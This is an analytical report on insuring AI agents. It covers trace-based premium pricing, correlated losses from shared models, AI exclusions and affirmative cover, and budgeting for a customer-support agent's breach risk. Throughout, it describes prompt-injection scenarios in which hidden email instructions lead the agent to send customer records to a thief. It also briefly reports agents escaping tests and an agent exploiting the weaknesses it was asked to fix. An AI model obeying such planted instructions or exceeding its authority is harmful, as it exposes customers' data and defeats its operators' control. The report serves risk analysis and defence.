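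The scoring starts by sorting each action into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message, moving money or deleting. Fixed rules then rate the action on five qualities: how irreversible it is, how much it affects (its blast radius), how uncertain the agent was, how early in the task it came, and how clearly the log would prove that the agent caused the harm. The score for one action is

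irreversibility × (w₁ × blast radius + w₂ × uncertainty + w₃ × timing + w₄ × attribution)

where the weights w add up to 1 and depend on the type of work, and blast radius is rescaled to lie below 1. Irreversibility multiplies everything else, so an action that changes nothing scores zero.

| Action | Irreversibility |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching | 0 |
| Editing a file that has saved earlier versions | 0.10 |
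| Adding a database record that can be rolled back | 0.20 |
| Sending an email | 0.80 |
| Completing a payment | 0.90 |
| Permanently deleting data | 1.00 |

The trace's overall score R is 60% of the average action score plus 40% of the average among the worst fifth of actions, so one dangerous step can dominate a long and harmless log. A curve turns R into p, the probability of a claim. With the default settings,

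p = 1/(1 + e^(3 − 6R))

The policy terms come in next. The insurer's expected payout is

L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible, C is the limit, and ρ is the share of each claim that the customer agrees to bear. The discount v depends on how well the agent's part in the loss can be proved from the log. For a $500,000 breach with a $50,000 deductible and a $300,000 limit, the last term is $300,000. With a 2% chance of a breach, v = 0.9 and ρ = 0, the expected payout is $5,400. If an attack hides its source, as EchoLeak could, v might be 0.5, which would reduce the expected payout to $3,000 and leave the company to bear the difference.

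The premium adds two charges to the expected payout:

P = (1 + θ) × E[L] + λ × CVaR₉₅(L)

The θ term covers running costs and profit. CVaR₉₅ is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, and λ is the insurer's charge for keeping money ready to cover them.

Xu and colleagues price the risk of a coding agent that fixes a date error and then converts a company's live database. Eight of its ten actions score zero, the edit scores 0.081, and the conversion, which the agent ran without a trial run, scores 0.621. The trace score is 0.29 and the chance of failure is 22.1%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The conditional value at risk (CVaR₉₅) is about $18,327. The premium is $12,324, the sum of the expected loss plus 5% (θ = 0.05), 30% of CVaR₉₅ (λ = 0.3) and a $50 fee.

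The CVaR₉₅ figure looks too low. If failure has a 22% chance, the worst 5% of cases are all failures, and their average loss is at least $29,200. That would put the premium at $15,600 or more. Either premium is far too high for a task where failure costs at most $29,200, given that the paper assumes a human review costs a software company $80. The sensible response is to stop the agent before the conversion and have someone check it, which the method would also lead to.

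### What the tests measured

The largest improvement in the paper comes from a simulation in which Xu and colleagues generated 25,000 episodes for four kinds of customer, whose average assets at risk ranged from $2,000 for read-only work to $250,000 for financial operations. Charging everyone the same flat premium missed the true expected loss by $17,700 per episode on average, and pricing from traces cut the error to $569. Under the flat premium, customers with little at risk overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while financial customers received a subsidy of up to $55,000. In a further simulation, the overcharged customers left and the flat premium rose towards the cost of the riskiest group.

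The $569 mostly reflects how informative the simulated logs were. The program drew a true failure probability for each episode and then created the log from that probability plus a little noise, so any sensible reading of the log would recover most of the probability. The estimated and true probabilities had a rank correlation of 0.948, where 1 is a perfect ordering. On 5,000 real runs by coding agents, the signal was much weaker. Given one failed run and one successful run, the score ranked the failed run as riskier 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A trained neural network did so 68% of the time.

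Xu and colleagues also had an expert check the method's labels for 300 real coding traces, and the expert accepted 295 unchanged. This is weaker support than it sounds because the expert's sheet already contained suggested labels. In the reviewed sheet, the reasoning behind the loss was marked fully convincing in 53.7% of cases and partly convincing in the rest. As Xu and colleagues point out, the check tests whether the labels are reasonable, not whether the dollar amounts are right.

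On 1,000 real coding traces, sending an episode to review whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost of the review cut CVaR₉₅ by 72%, to about $3,070. This policy reviewed 18.8% of episodes. A simple rule that reviewed every deletion, payment and database action covered 25.7% of episodes and left CVaR₉₅ at about $5,020. Better pricing without review did not change CVaR₉₅, since a premium only moves a loss to the insurer.

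The comparison between the two rules is useful, but the 72% depends partly on assumptions. The customers and losses attached to the real traces are hypothetical, and the saving from a review is the expected loss multiplied by an assumed effectiveness.

No one has checked these results against insurer payments, because no such payments exist. The dollar amounts rest on 31 public cases. Xu and colleagues also compared their categories of loss with 10,037 incidents in a public database and re-ran the analysis 500 times with altered assumptions. Those runs can show whether the ranking of methods depends on the assumptions, but not whether a $12,324 premium should have been $1,000. Xu and colleagues present the results as evidence about which policies work better than others, not as final insurance rates.

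The method has further problems with data theft from the support agent. It scores reading as zero, which suits accidents such as a deleted database but misses much of the danger in a theft. It does score the email that carries the stolen records out, but it also scores every legitimate reply. An agent that leaks data by loading a web address, as in SalesBleed, might score zero, because the log would show only a look-up.

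The default curve is also far off for this kind of work. For an ordinary reply in which the agent looks up two records and sends one email, the formula gives a 28% chance of failure, using the weights for support work, a blast radius of 0.1, and the same uncertainty and attribution as the database conversion. If the support agent sends 10,000 replies a year and has a 5% yearly chance of a breach, the chance is about one in 200,000 per reply. Xu and colleagues expect insurers to refit the curve for each type of work from a small set of labelled examples, but such a set would probably contain no thefts.

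Even the direction of the score may be wrong. Failures in the coding runs tended to involve more risky tool use, but agents in a customer-service benchmark often failed by doing too little, because company policy blocked them. Xu and colleagues assigned 88 of the 1,000 real traces to support customers, but those traces also came from coding agents.

In *Insuring Every Action*, Chen (2026) proposes pricing each action before the agent takes it. If the price exceeds what remains of a fixed reserve, a safe default replaces the action, such as a draft for a person to approve. In tests on databases, refunds, and retail and airline bookings, the reserve needed to let agents use half of their authority varied 22-fold.

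### Losses that share a cause

The proof behind trace pricing assumes that episodes are independent. Ordinary insurance relies on the same assumption, because when losses are independent, the average loss per policyholder varies less as an insurer adds policyholders. If each company has a 2% yearly chance of a $500,000 breach, its expected yearly loss is $10,000, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) of $70,000. Across 10,000 independent companies, the standard deviation of the average loss is $700.

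A shared cause stops this from working. Suppose that with probability q the year brings a failure that affects everyone who uses the same AI model. Xu and colleagues show that as the number of policyholders grows, the variance of the average loss (the square of the swing) doesn't fall to zero but approaches

q(1 − q) × (average loss in a shared-failure year − average loss in an ordinary year)²

The number of policyholders does not appear in the formula, so adding more of them can't reduce the result.

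If the shared failure happens one year in fifty (q = 0.02) and breaches 40% of companies, the average loss is $200,000 in a bad year and $10,000 in an ordinary one. The formula gives 0.02 × 0.98 × $190,000², and the square root is $26,600.

| Policyholders | Swing if all losses are independent | Swing with the shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $70,000 | $81,900 |
| 100 | $7,000 | $27,700 |
| 10,000 | $700 | $26,600 |
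| 1,000,000 | $70 | $26,600 |

The shared failure raises the price of insurance more than it raises expected loss. Each company's expected loss rises only from $10,000 to $13,800. But an insurer that collected exactly $13,800 from each of 10,000 customers would have $138 million to pay $2 billion of claims in a bad year. To be sure of paying, it would need another $1.86 billion in reserve. If its investors want 8% a year on that money, the cost is $14,900 per customer, more than the whole expected loss.

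So cover for the shared failure alone would cost about $18,900 a year and remove an expected loss of $4,000. A company that could survive a $500,000 breach should decline it, and both insurer and company may prefer a policy that excludes the shared failure. Xu and colleagues conclude that limits, reinsurance, exclusions or a public backstop must deal with this part of the risk, no matter how well insurers price individual agents.

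The same calculation shows that premiums can mislead a company about its expected loss. A company that was quoted $30,000 and assumed a 60% loss ratio would infer an expected loss of $18,000, when most of the premium might cover the insurer's cost of capital. To set its security budget, the company needs its own expected loss, which doesn't depend on whether other companies have losses in the same week.

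### How losses could accumulate

Insurers call the build-up of exposure to a single event accumulation. The mechanisms that RAND lists, as Hinton reports them, include:

- **Universal attacks.** One technique works against many AI systems at once, as one software flaw does in ordinary cyberattacks.
- **Common model dependency.** Many companies rely on the same few suppliers of models and cloud services, so one supplier's failure reaches all its customers.
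- **AI as a force multiplier.** Attackers use AI to phish, find flaws and write malware faster, which increases losses even at companies that run no agents.
- **Legal shock.** A court ruling or enforcement action makes a widespread practice grounds for claims against many companies at once, possibly years after they adopted it.

Every attack in Gray Swan's benchmark had worked against several models, which is some evidence for universal attacks. Nobody has measured what share of real agents one such attack would breach (40% in the example) or how often one would happen (q). The swing that pooling can't remove would rise from $26,600 to about $41,400 if q were 5%, and fall to about $13,400 if q were 0.5%.

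Buying from different suppliers spreads risk less than it seems to. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) reports research by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen, which warns that AI losses can spread even where providers differ. One reason is that two vendors may have built their products on the same model. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) makes this point about insurers' own risk models, and it should also apply to support agents. An insurer would need to ask which model a product runs on, and the answer can change. For example, in one of Anthropic's coding tests, an older model handled 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1.

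Sharing a model also has a benefit, because one repair reaches everyone who uses it, as Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak did. Whether a shared flaw causes losses for many users at once therefore depends partly on whether defenders or attackers find it first.

Opinions differ on how urgent the problem is. Leung and colleagues consider dependence on a few models the only truly new obstacle to insuring AI. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but could not readily price an AI provider's mistake that hit many customers at once. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report, judges accumulation risk from AI to be low for now, or manageable through exclusions, because most uses are narrow and the market is young. But it also calls accumulation the greatest uncertainty in the premium and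 expects the risk to grow quickly as companies depend more on a few model providers.

### Salesloft Drift

The closest thing so far to a shared loss through an AI vendor happened in August 2025. It involved Salesloft's Drift, which CyberScoop describes as an AI chat agent for sales and leads. Companies had connected Drift to their Salesforce customer records using OAuth tokens, which let one program into another without a password. According to the Google Threat Intelligence Group, an attacker used stolen tokens to export large volumes of data from Salesforce customers between about 8 and 18 August. Google knew of more than 700 organizations that might have been affected.

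The security firm Mandiant traced the theft to Salesloft's GitHub account, which hackers had entered between March and June. They downloaded private code, then moved to the cloud systems that ran Drift and took the tokens, according to ThaiCERT's *Data Leak in Salesloft Drift Traced to GitHub Breach* (2025). Prompt injection was not the cause, and a connected program without AI would have exposed its customers in the same way.

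The case is therefore good evidence that an AI vendor can become a common cause of loss, but it doesn't help estimate how often a shared model will fail. It also fits IBM's finding that compromised applications and plug-ins are among the most common routes into AI systems. The 700 organizations are those that may have been affected, and Google did not estimate the cost.

A filter for hidden instructions would not have helped here. Tokens with narrower permissions would have limited what the thieves could export, and shorter-lived tokens would have given them less time. Google advised customers to review every outside program connected to Drift and replace its credentials, so the work falls on customers even though the break-in was at the vendor.

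An insurer might have received dozens of these claims in the same month, from companies of different sizes and industries, each reporting a theft from its own Salesforce records. It could have foreseen that the claims would arrive together only by asking its policyholders whether they used Drift.

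## How insurers are covering and excluding AI losses

An insurer that can't price AI losses can exclude them, cover them at a price based on judgement, or leave its policy wording unchanged and wait. RAND's September 2026 report on the insurability of AI found American insurers doing all three, with most waiting. According to Hinton, RAND used filings with state regulators to identify the insurers that excluded AI, and counted insurers as silent if they had neither excluded nor covered it. An insurer can exclude AI losses from one kind of policy and stay silent in another, so a buyer has to check each policy.

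### What the exclusions remove

ISO, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that appears in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies. Its three optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' association Big "I", describes them.

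| Form | Policy it changes | Harm it excludes if generative AI gave rise to it |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations liability | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. ISO defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. That would include a support agent that writes its own emails.

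These exclusions change little for data theft, though, because general liability policies mainly pay for injured people and damaged property. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recounts how ISO spent the 2000s and 2010s removing coverage for digital losses from these policies. The exclusions would matter more if the agent gave a customer advice that led to an injury.

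The insurer W. R. Berkley went much further with an exclusion for directors and officers, errors and omissions (professional mistakes), and fiduciary liability policies. It removes coverage for claims based on "any actual or alleged use" of AI "by any person or entity". CSIS points out that a plaintiff need only allege that AI was involved for the exclusion to apply. The exclusion also extends to a company's AI policies, staff training, vendors and public statements about AI. If the support agent leaked customer records and shareholders sued the directors for poor oversight, a directors' policy with this wording would probably not pay, even if the company's cyber policy covered the leak itself.

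*The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions. Sources differ on how often regulators approve such filings. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a report that state regulators approved more than 80% of the requests. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* gives an approval rate of just over 41%, with less than 1% refused. Both could be right if most filings in the lower count were still awaiting a decision, since regulators approved at least 97% of those they had decided.

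An insurer with an approved exclusion may never use it. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to do so. RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted the ISO forms, and the Verisk vice president who helped write them didn't know either, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A co-founder of Testudo predicted that 95% of insurers would use the forms immediately, but Testudo sells cover to companies that lose theirs. As of July 2026, no leading court case had settled how to interpret the exclusions.

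Some insurers cover AI losses but cap the payout with a sub-limit, which is a lower maximum for one kind of loss within a larger policy. A $100,000 sub-limit for AI losses would raise the company's share of the earlier $500,000 breach from $200,000 to $400,000, although its policy would still appear to cover AI.

### Policies that name AI

There is a small market for affirmative cover, insurance that expressly covers AI losses. The table lists the best-known products, as described by RAND, CSIS, Leung and colleagues, and the insurers.

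| Insurer | What the policy covers | Highest limit, where published | What the insurer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | An AI system that performs worse than an agreed target | Set for each guarantee | The system's accuracy or error rate |
| AXA XL (addition to a cyber policy) | Poisoned training data, use of material without permission, breaches of AI regulation | – | – |
| Coalition (addition to a cyber policy) | Security failures and fraudulent payment instructions that involve AI, including deepfakes | – | – |
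| Armilla | Model errors and agent failures, including false outputs | $25 million | Model quality, repeatedly |
| AIUC | False outputs, copyright infringement and data leaks by agents | $50 million | An audit against AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents |

These products insure different things. Munich Re's aiSure, sold since 2018, covers guarantees about an AI's performance, so it suits companies whose AI makes measurable predictions, such as a mortgage-screening tool. RAND lists a wider range of losses that Munich Re insures, including privacy violations and harmful content.

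AXA XL's *Gen AI endorsement for CyberRiskConnect*, an addition to its cyber policy, is for companies that build their own generative AI. CSIS notes that it does not apply to companies that use someone else's model, as most companies with a support agent do. The underlying policy might still cover a theft.

On paper, AIUC's policy is the closest match for the support agent, because it names data leaks and insures agents specifically. Testudo's policy could also fit, since it covers the accidental disclosure of protected information in AI outputs, and Testudo expects to insure customer-service chatbots, among other uses. But Testudo describes this as liability cover, which pays what a company owes to other people. A company with only this cover might have to pay its own costs, such as notifying people and monitoring their credit. Those costs were most of what Chubb reimbursed after the theft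 of 4 million people's data.

The insurers also differ in how closely they examine the AI systems they cover. AIUC ties its cover to an audit, and Armilla requires ongoing assessments of the model, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. Testudo promises to avoid invasive, time-consuming audits, which makes its policy easier to buy but leaves the company with less information about what a particular agent can do.

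Prices for AI coverage are harder to find than coverage limits. RAND found that no insurer had filed a standalone AI policy with state regulators, so nobody can yet use price filings to infer expected AI losses the way Woods and colleagues did for cyber losses. Leung and colleagues note that several of the AI products are surplus-lines policies, a less regulated kind of insurance that can leave the buyer with less protection if the insurer fails.

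Demand is also uncertain. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, cited by CSIS, more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for policies that expressly covered generative AI. *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance* (Snape, 2026) reports a less optimistic view from Neil Kessler, who runs the insurance wholesaler CRC Specialty. He thinks businesses recognize the risk but that talking to them about potential losses and budgets will be harder. His view is probably the better guide to sales, because the survey respondents didn't have to buy anything.

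### A map of 1,430 positions

Leung and colleagues tried to chart the whole market by comparing 55 AI threats with 26 insurance items: 14 products that cover AI, six older kinds of policy, such as cyber, and six exclusions or expected exclusions. Three people separately coded every pair, using product pages, regulatory filings and trade press, and settled disagreements by discussion.

| Position on the threat | Pairs | Share of all pairs | Share of pairs with any position |
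|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No public position | 969 | 67.8% | – |

The map is based on insurers' public statements. If a product page names a threat, the pair counts as covered, whatever the contract says. Leung and colleagues therefore treat 52.7% as an upper bound and expect that coding the contracts would give a much lower figure. They could not check it against claims because none of the insurers selling affirmative cover had published its losses.

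The percentage also depends on the choice of products. More than half of the 26 items are products designed to cover AI, and Testudo's policy, on sale since January 2026, counts as much as all standard cyber policies combined. A map weighted by premium income would probably be mostly silent. The figure for exclusions could be too low, because the coders read the ISO forms narrowly and counted them as excluding only three threats, compared with 39 for Berkley's exclusion.

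In a companion study, Leung and colleagues compared the map with 3,054 public incidents. Seven products covered model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but none of the incidents involved it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common type of recent incident. Insurers may prefer risks they can measure, such as accuracy falling below an agreed level. Drift also seldom makes the news, so its absence from the incidents is weak evidence about how often it happens.

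None of the 26 items expressly covers or excludes the lethal trifecta itself, the combination of three abilities that lets an attacker steal data through an agent. Leung and colleagues advise companies to remove one of them before relying on insurance.

### The support agent's theft under a cyber policy

A company with a support agent probably already has a cyber policy that doesn't mention AI. Such a policy might still cover AI losses, a possibility called silent AI exposure. Most cyber policies pay after a specific security event, such as unauthorized access to a computer system, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters story. Whether the theft counts as such an event depends on how the policy describes each step.

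An AI agent might follow instructions in an attacker's email, search the customer database with its own valid login and send the records out in an ordinary reply. The attacker never logs in, guesses a password or breaks any software. An insurer could argue that every access was authorized, because the company gave the agent permission to read mail, search the database and reply.

The company could answer that it never authorized the attacker to see the records, and that the attacker used the agent as a tool to get into the database. The question is still contested, but Leung and colleagues expect injection claims to remain mainly cyber claims. Cyber insurers have absorbed new kinds of attack before, such as ransomware, and many injection attacks end in data theft, which cyber policies already cover.

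The company might also compare the agent to an employee tricked by a thief. That comparison could hurt its claim, because insurers often treat such deception, which they call social engineering, separately. Chubb advises brokers to check for social engineering sub-limits that could restrict payment for AI losses.

A company may also be able to claim without arguing about access, because many cyber policies cover privacy events, in which personal data reach someone who should not have them. If the wording doesn't require a break-in, the company only has to show that the disclosure was unauthorized. Chubb, which sells cyber insurance, suggests that risk managers ask whether their cyber policy treats chatbot breaches as privacy events, and which wording supports the answer. An insurer's advice to ask is a good sign that the answer isn't obvious from ordinary wording.

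The table applies the same reasoning to four losses involving the support agent. It lists likely outcomes under a policy that does not mention AI, and any particular contract could differ.

| What happens | Is there an attacker? | Does someone get in without permission? | Would a silent cyber policy pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen access token to export customer records | Yes | Yes | Probably |
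| A hidden instruction makes the agent email records to a thief | Yes | Disputed | Probably, though the insurer may contest it |
| The agent sends one customer's records to another by mistake | No | No | Only if the policy covers accidental disclosure |
| The agent approves refunds that it should have refused | No | No | Probably not |

A typical buyer would probably not notice the difference between the first two rows when buying the policy, but after a theft that difference could be worth several million dollars.

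### When the agent errs and nobody attacks

The last two rows worry insurers most. Reuters spoke to eight executives after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that agents had escaped from tests and attacked outside companies. Karthik Ramakrishnan, chief executive of Armilla, said that cyber policies would cover some losses caused by agents, but that the harder cases have no conventional attacker and perhaps no misuse of a login. Reuters gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to repair weaknesses. The agent exploits one of them, moves through other systems and exposes sensitive data.

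Beazley, QBE and MSIG are reviewing their cyber policy wording for AI losses. Insurers are mostly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI, not adding exclusions. QBE told Reuters that losses remain covered if an AI event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Beazley said it was developing new cover, and Hinton reports that its cyber and technology policies now expressly address attacks that use AI. That wording helps a company attacked by a criminal using AI tools, which is a different problem from a mistake by the company's own agent.

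Some executives are also discussing narrower exclusions. One would apply to events in which a single AI model contributes to losses at many companies. Another concerns losses from an agent that works as designed but makes an expensive decision, such as approving refunds. Some insurers may treat those losses as outside cyber insurance. ISO confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting exclusions for agentic AI, so the standard forms could soon address agents directly.

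Whether an insurer pays a claim may depend on how the policy defines "user". CSIS describes advice, based on input from about 700 security chiefs, that companies check this definition. If a user must be an employee or a contractor, the policy may not cover what an agent does on its own.

### One company, several policies

Even a company with good cyber cover may need other policies for its agent. Hinton (2026), in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*, reports on a September 2026 publication by AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM. It sets out four ways in which AI could cause a loss:

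- a payment fraud that uses a deepfake;
- a data breach involving AI;
- a defective AI output that causes someone else a loss;
- an outage at an important AI provider.

AXA XL and S-RM say that different policies apply to each type of loss, but don't name the policies. The likely candidates are crime, cyber, errors and omissions, and business interruption insurance. The support agent could plausibly cause three of the four losses, by leaking records, giving customers wrong information or going offline when its model's provider fails.

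A buyer who has all four policies can still face a gap. If an injected instruction makes the agent email customer records to a thief and tell hundreds of customers that their orders are free, the theft is a cyber claim, but the cost of the free orders might be classed as a professional mistake, a crime loss or an uninsured business cost. Each insurer has a reason to assign as much of the loss as it can to another policy, and each policy has its own deductible.

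The company will also have to prove what happened. S-RM's technical director warned that traditional logs may not be enough when prompts, retrieved documents or agent actions contributed to an incident. Xu and colleagues' pricing method lowers the expected payout when the log can't clearly show that the agent caused the harm. For the support agent, the useful evidence is the attacker's email, the database searches that followed and the exact reply. Keeping these records costs little compared with a disputed claim, but they contain customer data and need protection too.

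### Will cover grow or retreat?

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect fears about AI insurance to prove exaggerated. They argue that existing policies already cover much AI liability without mentioning AI, and that explicit AI coverage will start small and grow, as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance has grown, but their figure of $16.6 billion for the US market is probably too high, because AM Best puts US cyber premiums at $9.14 billion and Munich Re puts global premiums at nearly $15 billion.

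Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and CSIS does not think companies deploying AI can wait that long. It describes insurers as regulating by withdrawal. Many businesses are effectively prohibited from doing what they can't insure, because customers often refuse to work with suppliers who can't prove they have insurance.

The evidence that insurers are withdrawing AI coverage is strong for some kinds of policy but weak for data theft. Most of the exclusions CSIS discusses apply to general liability, directors' and professional policies. According to CSIS, standalone cyber insurance still covers privacy and security breaches involving AI. CSIS also reproduces a Geneva Association table of 14 AI risks and eight kinds of policy, which marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. But many of these combinations would not be covered anyway, since a crime policy, for example, was never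 meant to pay for a patent dispute.

CSIS argues more convincingly that a company can pass very little of the losses that insurers exclude back to the firm that built its model. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If the company running the support agent spends $10,000 a year on the model, it could recover at most $10,000 from the supplier after a $4 million breach. Model suppliers do protect customers against some copyright claims, but not against data theft by an attacker.

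Brokers dislike broad exclusions too. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said such exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Phillips adds that an insurer could use one to reject a claim for a loss caused mainly by human error, just because an AI tool was involved. Brokers have a financial interest in arranging cover, but both objections fit the wording of Berkley's exclusion.

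Researchers also disagree about whether insurance would make AI safer. Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that it can if the market is healthy. Insurers profit when their customers have fewer losses, so they have reason to inspect customers, require precautions and pay for research. Trout works at AIUC, though he finished the research before he joined and AIUC did not fund it. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, academics who studied cyber insurance, reached the opposite conclusion. They found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced few security requirements, and may have financed ransomware gangs by reimbursing ransoms.

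Trout accepts much of this history and adds another example. After a breach, insurers sometimes provide lawyers who stop investigators from sharing their findings with the company, because written findings could become evidence of negligence. This lowers the insurer's legal costs but leaves the company less able to prevent the next breach. Trout's proposed remedies include disclosure rules and having insurers check their customers continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire.

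The disagreement is partly about whether insurers can price AI risk at all. Trout calls the usual complaint about missing loss data "distracting and misleading", because every new risk lacks such data and testing an AI system is cheap. He points out that nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident every 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right, while a government report estimated one every 20,000. His argument is weaker for data theft, because tests can't show how often criminals will try. Trout also expects adaptive attackers to be less of a factor in AI risk than in cyber risk, but that is wrong for prompt injection, which always involves an attacker.

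The amount of cover available is a further obstacle. OpenAI reportedly has at most $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, far less than the claims it faces. GovAI thinks limits in the billions are achievable by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates. The shortage hardly affects the company with the support agent directly, because $25 million or $50 million is more than enough for it. But an underinsured model supplier has more reason to keep pushing losses onto its customers.

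### What a premium tells the buyer

The price of a silent policy probably doesn't reflect any estimate of the risk from a company's agent. Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker quoted by CSIS, found that general liability insurers don't model or price AI risks. AIUC estimated in July 2026 that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in unpriced silent cover. AIUC sells an alternative to silent cover, so its estimate deserves some caution, but GovAI also describes most of the exposure as unpriced. If a company's cyber premium stays the same after it deploys an agent, the most likely reason is that the insurer doesn't know about the agent.

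Insurers put more thought into the premium for an AI policy, but much of it may be a charge for uncertainty or for capital held against a failure that hits many customers at once. They may also set it crudely. Trout defends pricing by company size, scale of deployment and industry, because such prices still rise as companies use more AI, but they don't reflect the risk of a particular agent. An insurer that prices this way would charge the same for a support agent that can read the whole database as for one that can read only the sender's record, although the first has ten times the expected loss on the earlier figures.

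A buyer can learn more by asking for two quotes on the same policy, one with an AI exclusion and one without. Suppose a cyber policy costs $9,000 with the exclusion and $10,000 without it. The insurer is charging about $1,000 to cover AI losses, and at a 60% loss ratio it expects to pay about $600 a year for them. The support agent's assumed expected loss is $200,000 a year, so either the company has greatly overestimated its risk, or the insurer hasn't considered the agent, or the insurer expects to reject most of the claims.

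Comparing quotes for two coverage limits can also show roughly how likely an insurer thinks a large loss is. If the agent really has a 5% yearly chance of a $4 million breach, an insurer covering losses between $1 million and $2 million should expect to pay $50,000 a year, and at a 60% loss ratio it would charge about $83,000. If it instead charged $8,000 for that layer, its expected payout would be about $4,800, which implies a chance of roughly 0.5%. The company would have good reason to lower its own estimate if the insurer had audited the agent. If the insurer had asked only about revenue and industry, the quote would be an estimate for a typical company of that kind.

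The application form is worth reading alongside the price, because an insurer that asks nothing about a company's AI can't have based its price on what the company's agents can do. Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about how a company governs its AI. An insurer following the priorities that AXA XL and S-RM set out would ask for a list of AI systems, the data each can reach and the actions each can take.

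## A worked budget for one agent

If the company learns little about the support agent's risk from insurers' quotes, it has to budget from its own rough estimates. The example assumes a 5% yearly chance of a breach that costs $4 million. Claims records suggest that 5% is too high for a single agent, though an agent that receives a lot of hostile email could face a higher risk. Published breach costs range from about $200,000 for a typical breach to about $5 million for IBM's average. The company should therefore recalculate its budget using chances from 1% to 20% and costs from $200,000 to $5 million.

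### How far the answer moves

The table uses the Gordon–Loeb formula with the same controls as before, so the first $10,000 halves the chance of a breach.

| Yearly chance of a breach | Cost of a breach | Expected loss | 37% ceiling | Best spending | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $200,000 | $2,000 | $740 | $0 | $2,000 |
| 1% | $4 million | $40,000 | $14,700 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| 5% | $200,000 | $10,000 | $3,700 | $0 | $10,000 |
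| 5% | $4 million | $200,000 | $73,600 | $34,700 | $79,400 |
| 5% | $5 million | $250,000 | $92,000 | $40,000 | $90,000 |
| 20% | $4 million | $800,000 | $294,300 | $79,400 | $168,900 |
| 20% | $5 million | $1,000,000 | $367,900 | $90,000 | $190,000 |

The expected loss varies 500-fold, but the best budget ranges only from zero to $90,000, because the best budget grows roughly with the square root of the expected loss. The 37% ceiling grows in proportion to the expected loss, so it is least useful when the risk is large. In the last row, it is four times the best budget.

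The decision to run the agent is more robust than the budget. If the agent's work is worth $300,000 a year, it more than covers even the $190,000 total in the last row. In that case, an unprotected agent would lose the company $700,000 a year.

To show which input matters most, the table varies each one separately and keeps the others at their starting values. The last column gives the most the company could lose per year by sticking to $34,700 when a different budget would have been right.

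| Input | Range | Best spending | Cost of sticking to $34,700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breach | 1% to 20% | $10,000 to $79,400 | up to $44,700 |
| Cost of a breach | $200,000 to $5 million | $0 to $40,000 | up to $27,000 |
| Cost of halving the risk | $2,500 to $200,000 | $0 to $50,000 | up to $5,900 |

The chance of a breach affects the budget most, but only because 20% is four times the starting estimate while $5 million is barely above $4 million. The formula multiplies the two, so doubling either has the same effect. For a company with several billion dollars of revenue, where the average loss may be nearer $18 million, the cost of a breach would matter most. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that IBM's average for prompt-injection attacks is roughly $6 million, based on few cases. Using that figure would raise the budget from $34,700 to $44,800.

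Misjudging the controls wastes little money, but it can make the company think it is safer than it is. If halving the risk really takes $200,000, the company that spends $34,700 is only $5,100 a year worse off than if it had spent nothing. But it still has a 4.3% chance of a breach each year, while believing the chance is 1.1%.

### Lowering the chance, lowering the cost or buying cover

The table covers only one of the three ways of dealing with a risk that Ehrlich and Becker (1972) distinguished in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*. They were the first to make this distinction, according to Ihori and McGuire (2008) in *National Adversity*. Self-protection lowers the probability of a loss, as an injection filter does. Self-insurance lowers its size, as a cap on the records an agent can reach does. Market insurance leaves the loss as it is and pays the victim afterwards.

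A company can also self-insure after a breach. *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services* uses a two-stage model that separates spending before a breach from spending after it, to allow for remedies that nobody knew about when the company made its plan. This possibility is a reason to keep some money in reserve.

After spending $34,700 on protection, the company still expects to lose about $44,700 a year. An insurer that expects a 60% loss ratio would charge $44,700/0.6, or about $74,500, to cover all of it. A risk-neutral company would decline, because it would pay $29,800 a year more than it expected to get back.

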